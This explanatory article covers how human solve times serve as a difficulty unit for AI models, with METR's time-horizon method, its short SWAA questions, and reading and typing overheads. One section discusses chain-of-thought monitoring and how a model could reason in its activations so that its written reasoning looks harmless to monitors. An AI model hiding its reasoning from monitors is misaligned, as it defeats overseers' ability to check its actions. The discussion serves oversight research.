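# Human solve times for problems that take seconds to a few minutes

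## Human solve time as a yardstick for AI models

Human solve time is the time a person takes on a problem, from a stated starting point to a stated end point. AI researchers use it as a unit of difficulty. If a model correctly answers about half of the questions that take people a minute, they rate the model at one minute. This unit is appealing because a minute of work is easier for most people to picture than a score of 47 on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). Small timing errors hardly matter when the work lasts hours, but they matter a great deal for problems that take seconds to a few minutes. A model that must answer without writing out any reasoning succeeds mostly on these short problems.

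### The forward pass and the chain of thought

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It generates one token at a time by running the whole text through each layer of its network in order, which is called a forward pass. It then adds the new token to the text and runs the longer text through the same layers to get the next one. A page of output takes several hundred passes.

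In a single pass, the network does a vast number of calculations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated upper bounds on that limit for Google's Gemma 3 models. They broke the computation into elementary operations on one or two numbers and counted the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. (Adding 1,024 numbers takes a chain of only ten, because a machine can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on.) The longest chain was at most 4,490 operations in the smallest model and 11,662 in the largest. These operations are additions and multiplications, much smaller than a step of human reasoning, so the counts can't be converted into human seconds. The limit is still fixed for each model. Sheffield, Westover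 and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, used a similar measure and found that across open models it mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

Serial work consists of steps that must be done in order because each needs the result of the last. A person who needs one more step takes a little longer, but a model can't add a step in the middle of a forward pass. Chain of thought gets around this limit because the model writes out reasoning before it answers, and each written token becomes input for the next pass. An answer-only response omits the written reasoning.

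Models can be much more accurate when they reason in writing before answering. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three fairly small open models on the same questions with and without written reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems that need two to eight steps, the largest model (Qwen-2.5-32B) got 39.9% right when it had to answer at once and 93.8% when it could reason first. On MMLU, a set of questions from 57 school and professional subjects that mostly test factual knowledge, its accuracy rose only from 82.0% to 84.4%. Answer-only accuracy also fell as the number of dependent steps in a question rose, while accuracy with chain of thought hardly changed. Kurtulush concedes that the high scores on factual questions may be partly due to test items in the training data. The models are also small by 2026 standards, so the size of the gap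 may not carry over to the strongest ones.

"Answer-only" and "in a single forward pass" mean nearly the same thing, but an answer several tokens long takes several passes, and the later passes can use the earlier tokens. Kurtulush allowed up to 32 tokens on the word problems and states that this cap does not enforce a single pass. The cap does prevent the model from using a scratchpad, which is what matters here.

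### Why overseers care about unwritten reasoning

Overseers cannot read reasoning that a model never writes down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, base a case for AI safety on the reasoning that a model has to write down. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information moves upward through the layers, and a late layer can pass information back to an early one only through a token the model has written. The chain of thought therefore acts as working memory, and any long enough run of serial steps has to pass through it. A monitor (an automated system that reads the chain of thought and flags suspicious content) can then check those steps.

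The argument applies only to tasks that are hard enough. If a model can do the relevant reasoning in its activations, the numbers passed between its layers, its written reasoning can look harmless whatever the model is about to do. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. The research they asked for included tests of how well models reason without writing, for instance in a single forward pass.

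The concern has become more pressing since. In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow the model's chain of thought (The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). OpenAI calls preserving that ability a core goal of its research. The cause of the decrease is unclear. Sheffield and colleagues consider the public evidence consistent with a deeper forward pass, but OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

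An overseer would therefore like to know how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, in a unit people can interpret. Human solve time is one such unit. A model that can only solve problems this way if they take a skilled person about ten seconds is much less worrying than one that can solve ten-minute problems. How reassuring the ten-second figure should be depends on how it was obtained.

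### From Ngo's proposal to METR's time horizon

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Richard Ngo, 2023) proposed a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is usually treated as a threshold that a system has either crossed or not. A system is a t-AGI if it outperforms most human experts at most kinds of mental work when the experts have time t for each task. A 1-second AGI would have to outperform them at quick trivia, recognising objects and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A 1-minute AGI would also have to outperform them at answering questions about a short passage, looking up facts and blurring an image in Photoshop. The scale continues through hours and months to a year. Ngo thought that the systems of 2023 had reached one second and were close to one minute.

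He chose experts because laypeople have so little experience with most tasks that "beating most humans" at chess or programming means little. A commenter objected that an expert's solve time leaves out years of study, which a grandmaster draws on even when looking at a board for one second. The commenter suggested that the person should start out knowing only things that appear repeatedly on the internet. The objection is reasonable even for problems that look trivial, since one solver may remember what another has to work out.

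METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, turned the idea into a measurement. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, credit Ngo for it and point to related concepts in reports by Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra from 2020. They also changed it. Ngo fixes the time and asks who does better work within it. For most of their tasks, Kwa and colleagues fixed a pass mark and recorded how long it took people to reach it. They drew on more than 800 baselines (a baseline is one timed human attempt, or the time that researchers assign to a problem from such attempts) from baseliners, the people they timed, for a set of about 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each model:

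$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model solves a given task, and *t* is the human time for that task. Where several baseliners succeeded, *t* is the geometric mean of their times, excluding failed attempts. The geometric mean is an average taken on a logarithmic scale, so a few very slow solvers affect it less than they affect the ordinary mean. For times of 10, 10 and 80 seconds, the ordinary mean is 33 seconds and the geometric mean is 20. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns 0 into one half. The slope β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer.

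The remaining term, *h*, is the time horizon, which is the human solve time of problems that the model solves with a given probability, here 50%. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 0.5. The fitting procedure searches for the *h* and β that best match the model's record of successes and failures.

We can estimate β from Kwa and colleagues' finding that the horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter than the one at 50%. A factor of five gives β = ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86. If a model has a 50% horizon of 60 seconds and a question takes people 10 seconds, then β(ln 60 − ln 10) ≈ 0.86 × 1.79 ≈ 1.54. Since σ(1.54) ≈ 0.82, the formula predicts success on 82% of such questions. For questions that take people five minutes, it predicts 20%.

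The equation's form comes from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised tests, which estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together from right and wrong answers. Kwa and colleagues replaced the estimated difficulty with the logarithm of human time, so their results are in minutes and all depend on *t*.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where METR keeps its current figures, explains that *h* measures the difficulty of a task and that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so *h* is not how long a model can work on its own. At a 50% horizon, a model's chance of success can also vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the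 rest.

Kwa and colleagues placed models from GPT-2, at two seconds, to o3, at 110 minutes, on this scale. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks no longer gave reliable measurements above 16 hours. These measurements are for systems that use tools and reason in writing, but the formula requires neither. A researcher can take short problems with known human times, collect answer-only responses from a model, and fit the same curve. The result then depends heavily on the short human times.

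### Four questions for any solve time

Two researchers can both report that a problem takes people twelve seconds and mean quite different things by it. It takes four questions to find out what a figure of this kind stands for:

1. When does the clock start, and when does it stop?
2. Who was on the clock?
3. Did anyone observe the time, or did somebody estimate it?
4. What did the person do during it?

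The clock can start when the instructions appear, when the question appears, or when the solver finishes reading it. It can stop when the solver thinks of the answer, which others can't observe, or when the solver presses a key or clicks. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit.

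The choice of solvers can matter just as much. METR's baseliners had about five years of relevant experience on average. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real repairs to METR's code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it; one fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The contractors were also skilled programmers, but the maintainers knew where in the code to look.

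Some reported human solve times are estimates rather than measurements. Kwa and colleagues had no usable baselines for 21 tasks, so they estimated those times themselves. They also compared their contractors' times with the estimates that come with SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems. Annotators had estimated how long each fix should take an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code. These estimates were too low for the easiest problems in particular. Some of the gap exists because the contractors did not know the code, so it is hard to say how much comes from bad estimates.

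It is hardest to find out how a person spent the solve time, and this may matter most when a model gives only an answer. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour. Accordingly, one of the paper's main authors described the horizon in a January 2026 note for METR as the amount of *serial* human labour a model can replace. The same distinction applies to tasks that take ten seconds. One person may spend nearly all of that time scanning a list of forty names for the right one, whereas a forward pass can compare all forty at once. Another may spend the same ten seconds on four sums, each of which starts from the result of the last.

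### Ten seconds of overhead

Overhead is time that goes on instructions, reading, typing or clicking rather than on solving. It is often about as long for an easy problem as for a hard one, so its share grows as the problem shrinks. With ten seconds of it, the clock shows the following:

| Time spent solving | Time on the clock | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 100% |
| 1 minute | 1 minute 10 seconds | 17% |
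| 10 minutes | 10 minutes 10 seconds | 1.7% |
| 1 hour | 1 hour 10 seconds | 0.3% |

Because the formula takes the logarithm of *t*, the effect of inflated times depends on the percentage by which they are inflated. Fitting to inflated times makes the horizon too long, which makes the model look better than it is.

A timing overhead of ten seconds is realistic. Kwa and colleagues put the overhead of METR's usual set-up at seconds to tens of seconds, which is negligible for a task that takes an afternoon, but they judged it unacceptable for single-step tasks that take under two seconds. Similarly, a baseliner who glances at a phone for five seconds distorts a ten-second measurement but barely affects an hour-long one. According to a January 2026 note for METR, different conventions for human baselines could shift METR's horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. For a ten-second question, the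 convention of starting the clock at the instructions instead of at the question can double the measured human time.

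## METR's software questions of one to thirty seconds

METR could not measure the time horizons of the oldest language models until it had questions that take people only a few seconds. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Most of METR's tasks came from HCAST, its set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and the shortest of these take people about a minute. GPT-3 failed every HCAST task, so it had no measurable horizon. That left METR with models from 2023 onwards, and the trend through them depended on which models were included. In early work, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every six months across their 2023 and 2024 models, but about every three months across the 2024 models alone.

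METR built Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), a set of 66 questions that each represent one small step in a software developer's work. People take between 1 and 30 seconds to answer each one.

### What the questions ask

| Family | What the person does | Form |
|---|---|---|
| File selection | Picks the file that has some property, or that is worth reading in some situation | Multiple choice |
| Alert triage | Picks the team that should investigate an alert | Multiple choice |
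| Request routing | Picks the action that a request calls for | Multiple choice |
| Code completion | Supplies one missing word of code | Fill in |
| Math | Does simple arithmetic, either bare or in a software-themed word problem | Fill in |

In one question, the solver has to pick out the shell script (a file of commands for a computer's terminal) from run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. METR rates it at 3 seconds. That time applies to people who already know that shell scripts usually end in ".sh", such as developers, who need little more time than it takes to read the options. Someone who has never used a terminal might look at the four names for a minute and then guess. In another question, the solver has to pick the file most likely to have a password in it from credentials.txt, installation_notes.txt, main.py and launcher_win.exe.

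Kwa and colleagues wrote an initial 71 questions without running any model on them, and developed the prompt for the models on a separate set. If they had tested models while writing the questions, they might have favoured ones that separated old models from new, which would have exaggerated the trend.

This precaution doesn't cover everything, because a question written by one language model may suit other language models even if nobody looked at their results while writing it. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote many of the SWAA questions, according to a comment by Thomas Kwa on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025), a forum post that questioned METR's task ratings. Outsiders can't easily check whether the questions favor language models, because METR keeps them private so that developers can't train models on them.

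### A clock for two-second answers

METR's contractors normally work in the same software environment as the AI agents, while METR records their screens and sound. For SWAA, the overhead of that set-up would have lengthened the times and shrunk the relative differences between questions. If it had added ten seconds to every question, a 2-second question would have been timed at 12 seconds and a 15-second question at 25, reducing a more than sevenfold difference in difficulty to about twofold. METR would also have had no question with a rating anywhere near GPT-2's level.

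METR instead built a web app for SWAA, and members of its own staff with relevant expertise served as baseliners. The clock starts after the baseliner has read the general instructions and stops when they choose an answer, so the time includes reading the question. The staff probably also got quicker over a dozen or so questions of the same kind, though Kwa and colleagues don't report on this. Starting the clock late and using METR's staff both make the ratings shorter than a newcomer's times would be, which in turn shortens models' horizons.

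Baseliners get one selection on each multiple-choice question. With unlimited tries, anyone could find the answer in a couple of seconds by clicking through the four options. A wrong selection makes the attempt a failure, and its time doesn't count toward the rating. On fill-in questions, baseliners can keep trying until they get the right answer or skip the question, so a wrong first answer adds a few seconds to an attempt that may still succeed.

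Each multiple-choice question had four baselines and each fill-in question had three. Of the 249 baselines, 236 (95%) succeeded. For HCAST, METR kept 286 successful baselines out of about 460 attempts.

### From attempts to a rating

A question's rating is the geometric mean of the times of its successful baselines. Kwa and colleagues preferred it to the ordinary mean because it better predicts which tasks models solve. They attribute this to baseline times being roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve). According to Kwa's January 2026 note for METR, the ordinary mean would raise METR's averages by about 25%.

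That 25% also gives a rough idea of how precise a rating from four people is. For log-normal times, the ordinary mean exceeds the geometric mean by a factor of e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. A factor of 1.25 implies that σ is about 0.67. With four baselines, the standard error of the average logarithm is 0.67/√4, or about 0.33, which is a factor of 1.4 in either direction. If short questions vary as much as METR's tasks in general, a rating of 3 seconds is compatible with a typical time of about 2 to 4 seconds. These errors partly cancel out over 66 questions, but an error that all the baseliners share, such as being faster than most developers, doesn't.

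Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for leaving failed attempts out of their ratings for both short and long tasks. They couldn't afford enough baselines to work out how the chance of success on each task rises with time. They also judged that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models. Some contractors lacked the right expertise, some got bored or were interrupted, and METR's payment scheme rewarded them for giving up early on a task to move to one where they expected to earn more.

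Leaving out failures tends to make ratings too short, because slow solvers are more likely to run out of time or patience. abstractapplic illustrates this with two imaginary tasks, one that takes people 1 to 10 hours and one that takes 1 to 100 hours, with every duration in each range equally likely. METR in effect stops its baseliners at about eight hours, so successful attempts at both tasks would take about the same time, and the tasks would get similar ratings. One remedy is survival analysis, a statistical method that would treat a failed five-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than five hours. METR acknowledges that this would lengthen its ratings. Another remedy is to add the time spent on failed attempts to the total, as a success-adjusted time does.

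For SWAA, the choice matters much less. Only 13 attempts failed, so at most 13 questions have a rating that leaves someone out. The direction of the error is also less clear than for long tasks, because a failed attempt at a multiple-choice question is a wrong click, which may have been fast. For example, if four people take 2, 2, 3 and 9 seconds, the rating is 3.2 seconds. Without one of the people who took 2 seconds, the rating would rise to 3.8 seconds, and without the person who took 9 seconds, it would fall to 2.3 seconds.

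Kwa and colleagues also dropped the five questions that more than one baseliner failed, which cut the set from 71 to 66. This presumably removed some questions that were unclear or had a disputable answer, but the filter is coarse because only three or four people attempted each question. If half of all qualified people would get a multiple-choice question wrong, there is still a 5 in 16 chance that at most one of four baseliners would fail it, in which case METR would keep it. The filter doesn't change the rating of any remaining question. But if models were also likely to fail the dropped questions, removing them raises the models' success rates and so lengthens their horizons.

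As a result, METR's short and long ratings mean slightly different things. A 10-second rating is the typical time on a question that nearly every baseliner got right. On METR's longer tasks, often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed, and the rating is the typical time of those who do.

### What SWAA made measurable

With SWAA, METR could extend its trend back to 2019. The table shows average success rates from Kwa and colleagues, who used the closest available substitutes for the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5:

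| Model | SWAA | HCAST |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | not run, counted as 0% |
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% |
| o1 | 100% | 54% |

GPT-2's context window is too small for METR's agent software, so Kwa and colleagues assigned it a score of zero on all the longer tasks. Its 2-second horizon therefore depends entirely on its SWAA results.

Some of GPT-2's 40% is probably luck. A model that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, but METR's formula has no term for guessing. Kwa and colleagues note that this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and makes no meaningful difference to their results, but it could change GPT-2's own figure considerably. If every SWAA question had four options, a model that knew the answer to 20% of them and guessed on the rest would score 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 40%. With the slope of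 0.86 estimated earlier for METR's curves, lowering the success rate on the same questions from 40% to 20% shortens the horizon to about a third, or roughly 0.6 seconds. The real correction would be smaller because a missing word of code is harder to guess than one of four options.

GPT-4 and every later model that Kwa and colleagues ran on SWAA scored between 97% and 100%. The questions therefore can't rank current models, and their main effect is to keep the fitted curves near 100% for the shortest tasks.

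### The gap between thirty seconds and four minutes

Most SWAA questions take 2 to 15 seconds, while most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this gap limits how well they can measure horizons in between. GPT-3.5 solved 95% of the SWAA questions and 1% of the HCAST tasks, so its horizon must lie somewhere in the gap. Because hardly any tasks fall there, the estimate depends mostly on the shape of the curve that METR chose to fit. Models that answer without written reasoning do much of their work on problems of this length, so the gap makes them harder to rate with METR's tasks.

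Kwa and colleagues also report a jump in success rates where SWAA ends and HCAST begins, which their smooth curve doesn't capture. Task length may not be the only cause, since several other things change there. A SWAA task is a single question, whereas an HCAST task gives the model tools and lets it work through many steps. METR's staff did the human baselines for SWAA, and contractors did them for HCAST. The HCAST times also include reading the instructions, which took up a large share of the time in METR's recordings of its shorter HCAST tasks.

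Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the average success rate of all models against the logarithm of human time. Success fell by about 7 percentage points with each doubling of human time, and R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.83. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post on the same data, argues that the line looks good only in the SWAA range. When a commenter had Claude repeat the calculation without SWAA, the slope hardly changed (7.6 points per doubling instead of 7.2), but R² fell to 0.51. Longer tasks are still harder for models on average without SWAA, but within those longer tasks, human time predicts a model's success far less well than the original figure suggests.

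### Kwa's reasons for keeping SWAA

In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa rates SWAA's quality below that of some easy benchmarks outside software, such as the arithmetic word problems of GSM8K. He keeps it because the trend is very uncertain without it, and because the trend changes little whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds.

A rough calculation supports him. A little over six years separate GPT-2 from o3, whose horizon was 110 minutes. If GPT-2's horizon was 3 seconds, the horizon doubled about every 6.7 months between the two models. If it was half a second, the horizon doubled about every 5.4 months. METR's trend line also uses all the models in between, so changing GPT-2's horizon should affect its slope by less than that.

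abstractapplic found out what happens without SWAA. The post originally repeated METR's analysis using only the HCAST tasks that METR believes never appeared online, which left out SWAA and the three oldest models. The date at which the trend reached month-long tasks moved to mid-2039, whereas METR's full data put it before 2030. Megan Kinniment of METR pointed out that SWAA is private too and should have stayed in. With SWAA and the old models restored, the date came back to mid-2030. Kinniment also described an early METR chart that used only HCAST and models released within six months of each other. Projecting it just one year ahead gave a horizon of anywhere between 30 minutes and two years.

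Kwa's argument is convincing for the trend, but it doesn't help establish how long the horizons themselves are. In the same discussion, he thought it unlikely that GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have horizons ten times longer or shorter on a different benchmark. A tenfold error is tolerable for a trend that runs from seconds to hours, but it is much too large for judging whether a model can do two or twenty seconds' worth of human work without writing out its reasoning.

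### SWAA in the current version

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January revision of the measurements, still uses SWAA. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228. At least 51 of SWAA's 66 questions must therefore remain. METR's page of current results also lists a set of shorter software tasks among its sources.

METR did not remeasure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, because that would have required significant changes to the software through which models call tools. It kept their old horizons, including GPT-2's 2 seconds, and combined them with the new ones to draw the trend since 2019. It did remeasure the March 2023 version of GPT-4, whose horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5.

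## Reading and typing time in a short problem

METR's times for its longer tasks include both the time people spend solving the problem and the time they spend on everything else. In the recordings that Kwa and colleagues watched, this overhead took up between a quarter and three quarters of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, and they concede that this makes their times for short tasks hard to interpret. The range is too wide to correct for, since a task rated at ten minutes could involve anywhere from two and a half to seven and a half minutes of work.

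The baseliners also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding (redirecting network traffic to another machine), although METR had designed the tasks to need little background. This time is harder to classify because looking up a command is part of the job for a person, while a model that remembers the command from training skips that step.

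Estimates of solve time can be more precise for problems that take less than a minute, because researchers have measured how fast people read and type.

### Adding up small actions

Card, Moran and Newell (1980), in *The Keystroke-Level Model for User Performance Time with Interactive Systems*, proposed a way to predict how long an expert takes over a routine computer task. An analyst lists the small actions that the task requires, looks up a standard time for each, and adds them:

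$$T = T_K + T_P + T_H + T_D + T_M + T_R$$

The terms are the total times for keystrokes (K), pointing with the mouse (P), moving a hand between mouse and keyboard (H), drawing (D), mental preparation (M) and waiting for the computer to respond (R). According to the University of Toronto's *CSC 428F/2514F Notes 21* (1997), the analyst has to know in advance which method the person will use, and the prediction holds only if the person makes no errors.

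Kieras (1993), in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, gives these standard times:

| Action | Standard time |
|---|---|
| Press a key (K) | 0.28 s for an average typist, 0.12 s for an expert |
| Point with the mouse (P) | 1.1 s |
| Press or release the mouse button (B) | 0.1 s |
| Move a hand between mouse and keyboard (H) | 0.4 s |
| Routine thinking (M) | 1.2 s |

Deleting a file by dragging its icon to the trash can and then pointing back at the original window takes three pointing movements and two button actions, or 3 × 1.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 3.5 seconds. Kieras then adds thinking time. An experienced user needs two M's, one to decide on the deletion and one to find the icon, for a total of 5.9 seconds. A new user checks the screen at each step and needs seven M's, for a total of about 12 seconds. The number of M's therefore matters more than the exact constants,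 and Kieras calls choosing it the hardest part of the method. The constants also vary between teachers. DePaul University's *Constants and Rules for performing a GOMS Keystroke Analysis* lists 0.2 seconds for a keystroke and 1.35 for an M.

An M covers a brief pause, such as the one needed to remember a file name, but not the time spent solving a problem. When a task involves real thought, Kieras suggests imagining that the user already has the results written on a yellow pad and only has to enter them. The overhead of answering can then be defined as the time a person would need to enter an answer that is already on the pad.

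To enter a three-digit answer, the solver moves a hand from the mouse to the keyboard, types the digits and presses Enter, which takes 0.4 + 4 × 0.28 = 1.5 seconds. Checking the number before pressing Enter adds an M, for a total of 2.7 seconds. If the solver also has to click on the answer box first, the total is 4.0 seconds.

Measured typing speeds support the low figure for the keystrokes. In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018), Dhakal, Feit and colleagues recorded 168,960 volunteers as they each copied 15 sentences. The average gap between keypresses was 0.24 seconds. It was about 0.12 seconds for the fastest tenth of typists and 0.48 for the slowest tenth. Four keypresses have three gaps, so even the slowest tenth would need only about 1.4 seconds from the first digit to Enter. The volunteers had come to a website to test their typing, and their sentences contained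 few digits, so people may type numbers more slowly. But doubling the average typist's gaps would still add less than a second.

### A problem of sixty words

In a short problem, reading takes much longer than typing. *How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. Most adults fall between 175 and 300, so the 300 that textbooks often give as typical is near the top of the range.

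This problem is 60 words long:

> A school orders 14 boxes of pencils for its autumn term. Each box holds 24 pencils. The teachers hand out 95 pencils in the first week and another 68 in the second week. At the end of the month, a parent donates 3 more packs, each with 12 pencils. How many pencils does the school have after the parent's donation?

The solver has to work out 14 × 24 = 336, then 336 − 95 = 241, then 241 − 68 = 173, then 3 × 12 = 36, and then 173 + 36 = 209. If a person takes 45 seconds from when the problem appears until they press Enter, reading takes 15 of those seconds at 238 words per minute, and typing and checking the answer take about 3 seconds. That leaves about 27 seconds for five calculations, or a little over 5 seconds each.

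The 27-second remainder could easily be wrong by several seconds. It is about 32 seconds for someone who reads at 300 words per minute and doesn't check the answer, and about 20 seconds for someone who reads at 175 and has to click on the answer box.

The average speed may also be too fast for this kind of text. Brysbaert left out studies in which people had to study a text in order to retrieve facts from it, and a solver has to retrieve six numbers. Carver, a reading researcher whose theory Brysbaert discusses, put reading speed at about 200 words per minute when people expect a multiple-choice test and 138 when they have to memorise the text. At those speeds, the 60 words take 18 or 26 seconds. Reading speeds also varied more for short texts than for long ones, although short texts weren't read faster on average. In Kintsch and Monk's 1972 experiment, which is among the 190 studies, people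 read 46-word passages at only 107 words per minute. At that speed, a solver would have about 9 seconds left for the arithmetic.

### The same arithmetic in two hundred words

Now suppose that the problem is 200 words long because it also describes the school, the teachers and the parent, while the numbers and the answer stay the same. Reading it at 238 words per minute takes 50 seconds. If a person still solves it in 45 seconds, the subtraction gives an impossible result:

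| | 60 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the clock | 45 s | 45 s |
| Reading at 238 words per minute | 15 s | 50 s |
| Typing and checking | 3 s | 3 s |
| Left for solving | 27 s | −8 s |

The person must have read faster than average or skipped some of the text. Even at 300 words per minute, reading would leave only about 2 seconds for all five calculations. More likely, the person looked for the question at the end and then went back for the numbers. Carver put the speed of skimming at 450 words per minute, which would leave about 16 seconds.

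If the person does read every word at the average speed and still needs 27 seconds for the arithmetic, the total is 80 seconds. A benchmark would then rate the long version at 80 seconds and the short one at 45, although both need the same calculations. With the slope of 0.86 estimated earlier for METR's curves, a model with a time horizon of 45 seconds should solve 50% of 45-second problems and 38% of 80-second ones. The extra text may well distract a model and cause some more failures, but there is no reason to expect its success rate to fall by exactly the 12 percentage points predicted from the longer reading time.

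### Donders's subtraction and its weakness

Subtracting reading time from a total applies an old method. In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders published experiments that used reaction times to measure mental processes. People repeated a syllable as quickly as possible, and they took longer when they didn't know beforehand which syllable it would be. Donders reasoned that the two tasks were otherwise identical, so the difference was the time needed to recognise the syllable and choose the response.

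This reasoning holds only if mental stages happen one after another without overlapping, and adding a stage doesn't change the others. Psychologists have long objected that neither condition is guaranteed, and a word problem can violate both.

People begin solving before they finish reading. Someone who reaches "Each box holds 24 pencils" may multiply 14 by 24 at once. If they stop reading to multiply, subtracting the 15 seconds of reading time doesn't remove any of the multiplication time. If they multiply while reading the next few words, the two overlap, and subtracting the full reading time underestimates the solving time.

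Rereading causes an error in the opposite direction. The 15-second estimate covers only one reading, but a solver who has forgotten how many pencils the teachers handed out has to look back. Rereading 20 words takes about 5 seconds, which remain in the arithmetic time after the subtraction. The two errors may not cancel out.

One of METR's own questions shows how large the overlap can be. In that question, which is rated at 3 seconds, people pick which of four files is a shell script. The question and its options total about ten words, which take 2.5 seconds to read at the average speed. Pointing at an option and clicking adds 1.3 seconds by the standard times, for a total of 3.8 seconds with no time to think. At 300 words per minute, the total is still 3.3 seconds. METR's staff could have moved the mouse while reading, and could have stopped reading as soon as they saw "run.sh", the first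 option.

In the Keystroke-Level Model, Kieras drops an M when a practised user can think and move at the same time. A related method, CPM-GOMS, does not require actions to happen one after another, according to Michigan Tech. It can represent overlap, but the analyst must first find out which parts of the arithmetic a solver did while reading.

### Ways to handle reading time

One remedy is to have solvers read the problem and press a key to start the clock before they begin working. But a person can do the multiplication before pressing the key, which makes the recorded time too short. An experimenter could show the first 49 words of the pencil problem untimed and start the clock when the 11-word question appears. But the question is easy to guess, so some people would already have worked out the answer, 209. Hiding the story once the clock starts would prevent rereading, but it would also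 turn the problem into a memory test. METR's web app for its shortest questions avoids these difficulties by starting the clock after the general instructions, so the recorded time includes reading the question.

Another remedy is a read-only control. A second group reads the same text with a different last sentence, which tells them to type 209. Their average time covers reading and typing under the same conditions, so the experimenter doesn't have to rely on published speeds. The second group must be different people, because a person can read a problem for the first time only once. People in the control group don't need to remember the numbers, so they may read faster than the solvers. A comprehension question would make them read more carefully, but it would add another task.

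Subtracting a control time also makes the result less precise. Suppose the solvers average 45 seconds with a standard error of 5, and the control group averages 18 seconds with a standard error of 2. The difference is 27 seconds, with a standard error of √(5² + 2²) = 5.4. The relative error rises from 11% to 20%, despite the extra participants.

Reporting both the total time and an estimate that excludes reading and typing takes less work. For the pencil problem, a researcher would publish a total of 45 seconds and an estimate of roughly 27, along with the word count and how people entered their answers. Other researchers could then apply a different reading speed. They could also see when the entry method inflates a time, as when people have to draw an answer on a grid instead of typing three digits. The estimate is no more accurate, but readers can see how much depends on it.

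### Whether to remove reading at all

Typing time is easy to exclude on principle, because entering the digits is not part of working out the answer. Reading time is harder to exclude because it includes some of the solving. A person who reads "hand out" has to understand that the pencils leave the school and that the next step is therefore a subtraction. For some word problems, this is the hardest part. Subtracting all the reading time removes this thinking along with the eye movements.

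A language model also works on the problem as it processes the text. Each layer can combine information from a word with information from the words before it, so by the time the model reaches the final question, its activations at earlier words may already hold the product of 14 and 24. A person who multiplies while reading does something similar, so starting the clock after reading would leave out human work that the model also has to do.

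A person reads roughly in order, so the 200-word version takes more than three times as long to read as the 60-word version. A model runs both versions through the same number of layers, so the extra 35 seconds of human reading correspond to very little extra serial work for the model, meaning steps that depend on one another.

Researchers should include reading time when estimating how much human working time a model could replace, because a person doing the job would have to read the problem too. If they want to know how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, 80 seconds for the long pencil problem is misleading, and the 27 seconds of arithmetic are closer, despite the errors in the subtraction. A simpler precaution is to compare models only on problems of similar length, so that reading adds about the same number of seconds to each.

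## ARC puzzles timed on hundreds of members of the public

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test whether a machine can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The puzzles contain no words, so reading speed doesn't affect solve times, but people have to draw their answers, which takes much longer than typing three digits.

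Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of grids made up of coloured cells. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid and draw the result. In one puzzle, every group of fewer than three connected cells of the same colour turns green. Someone who has spotted the rule still has to find and recolour all the small groups in the new grid. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, and every cell of the answer has to be right. Under the rules in the *ARC AGI 2* repository, which holds the newer puzzles, people and AI systems both get two tries at each test grid.

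ARC puzzles rely on things nearly everyone knows, such as how to count and what symmetry looks like, so years of study should affect solve times much less than they do in chess or programming.

### 407 people in 90-minute sessions

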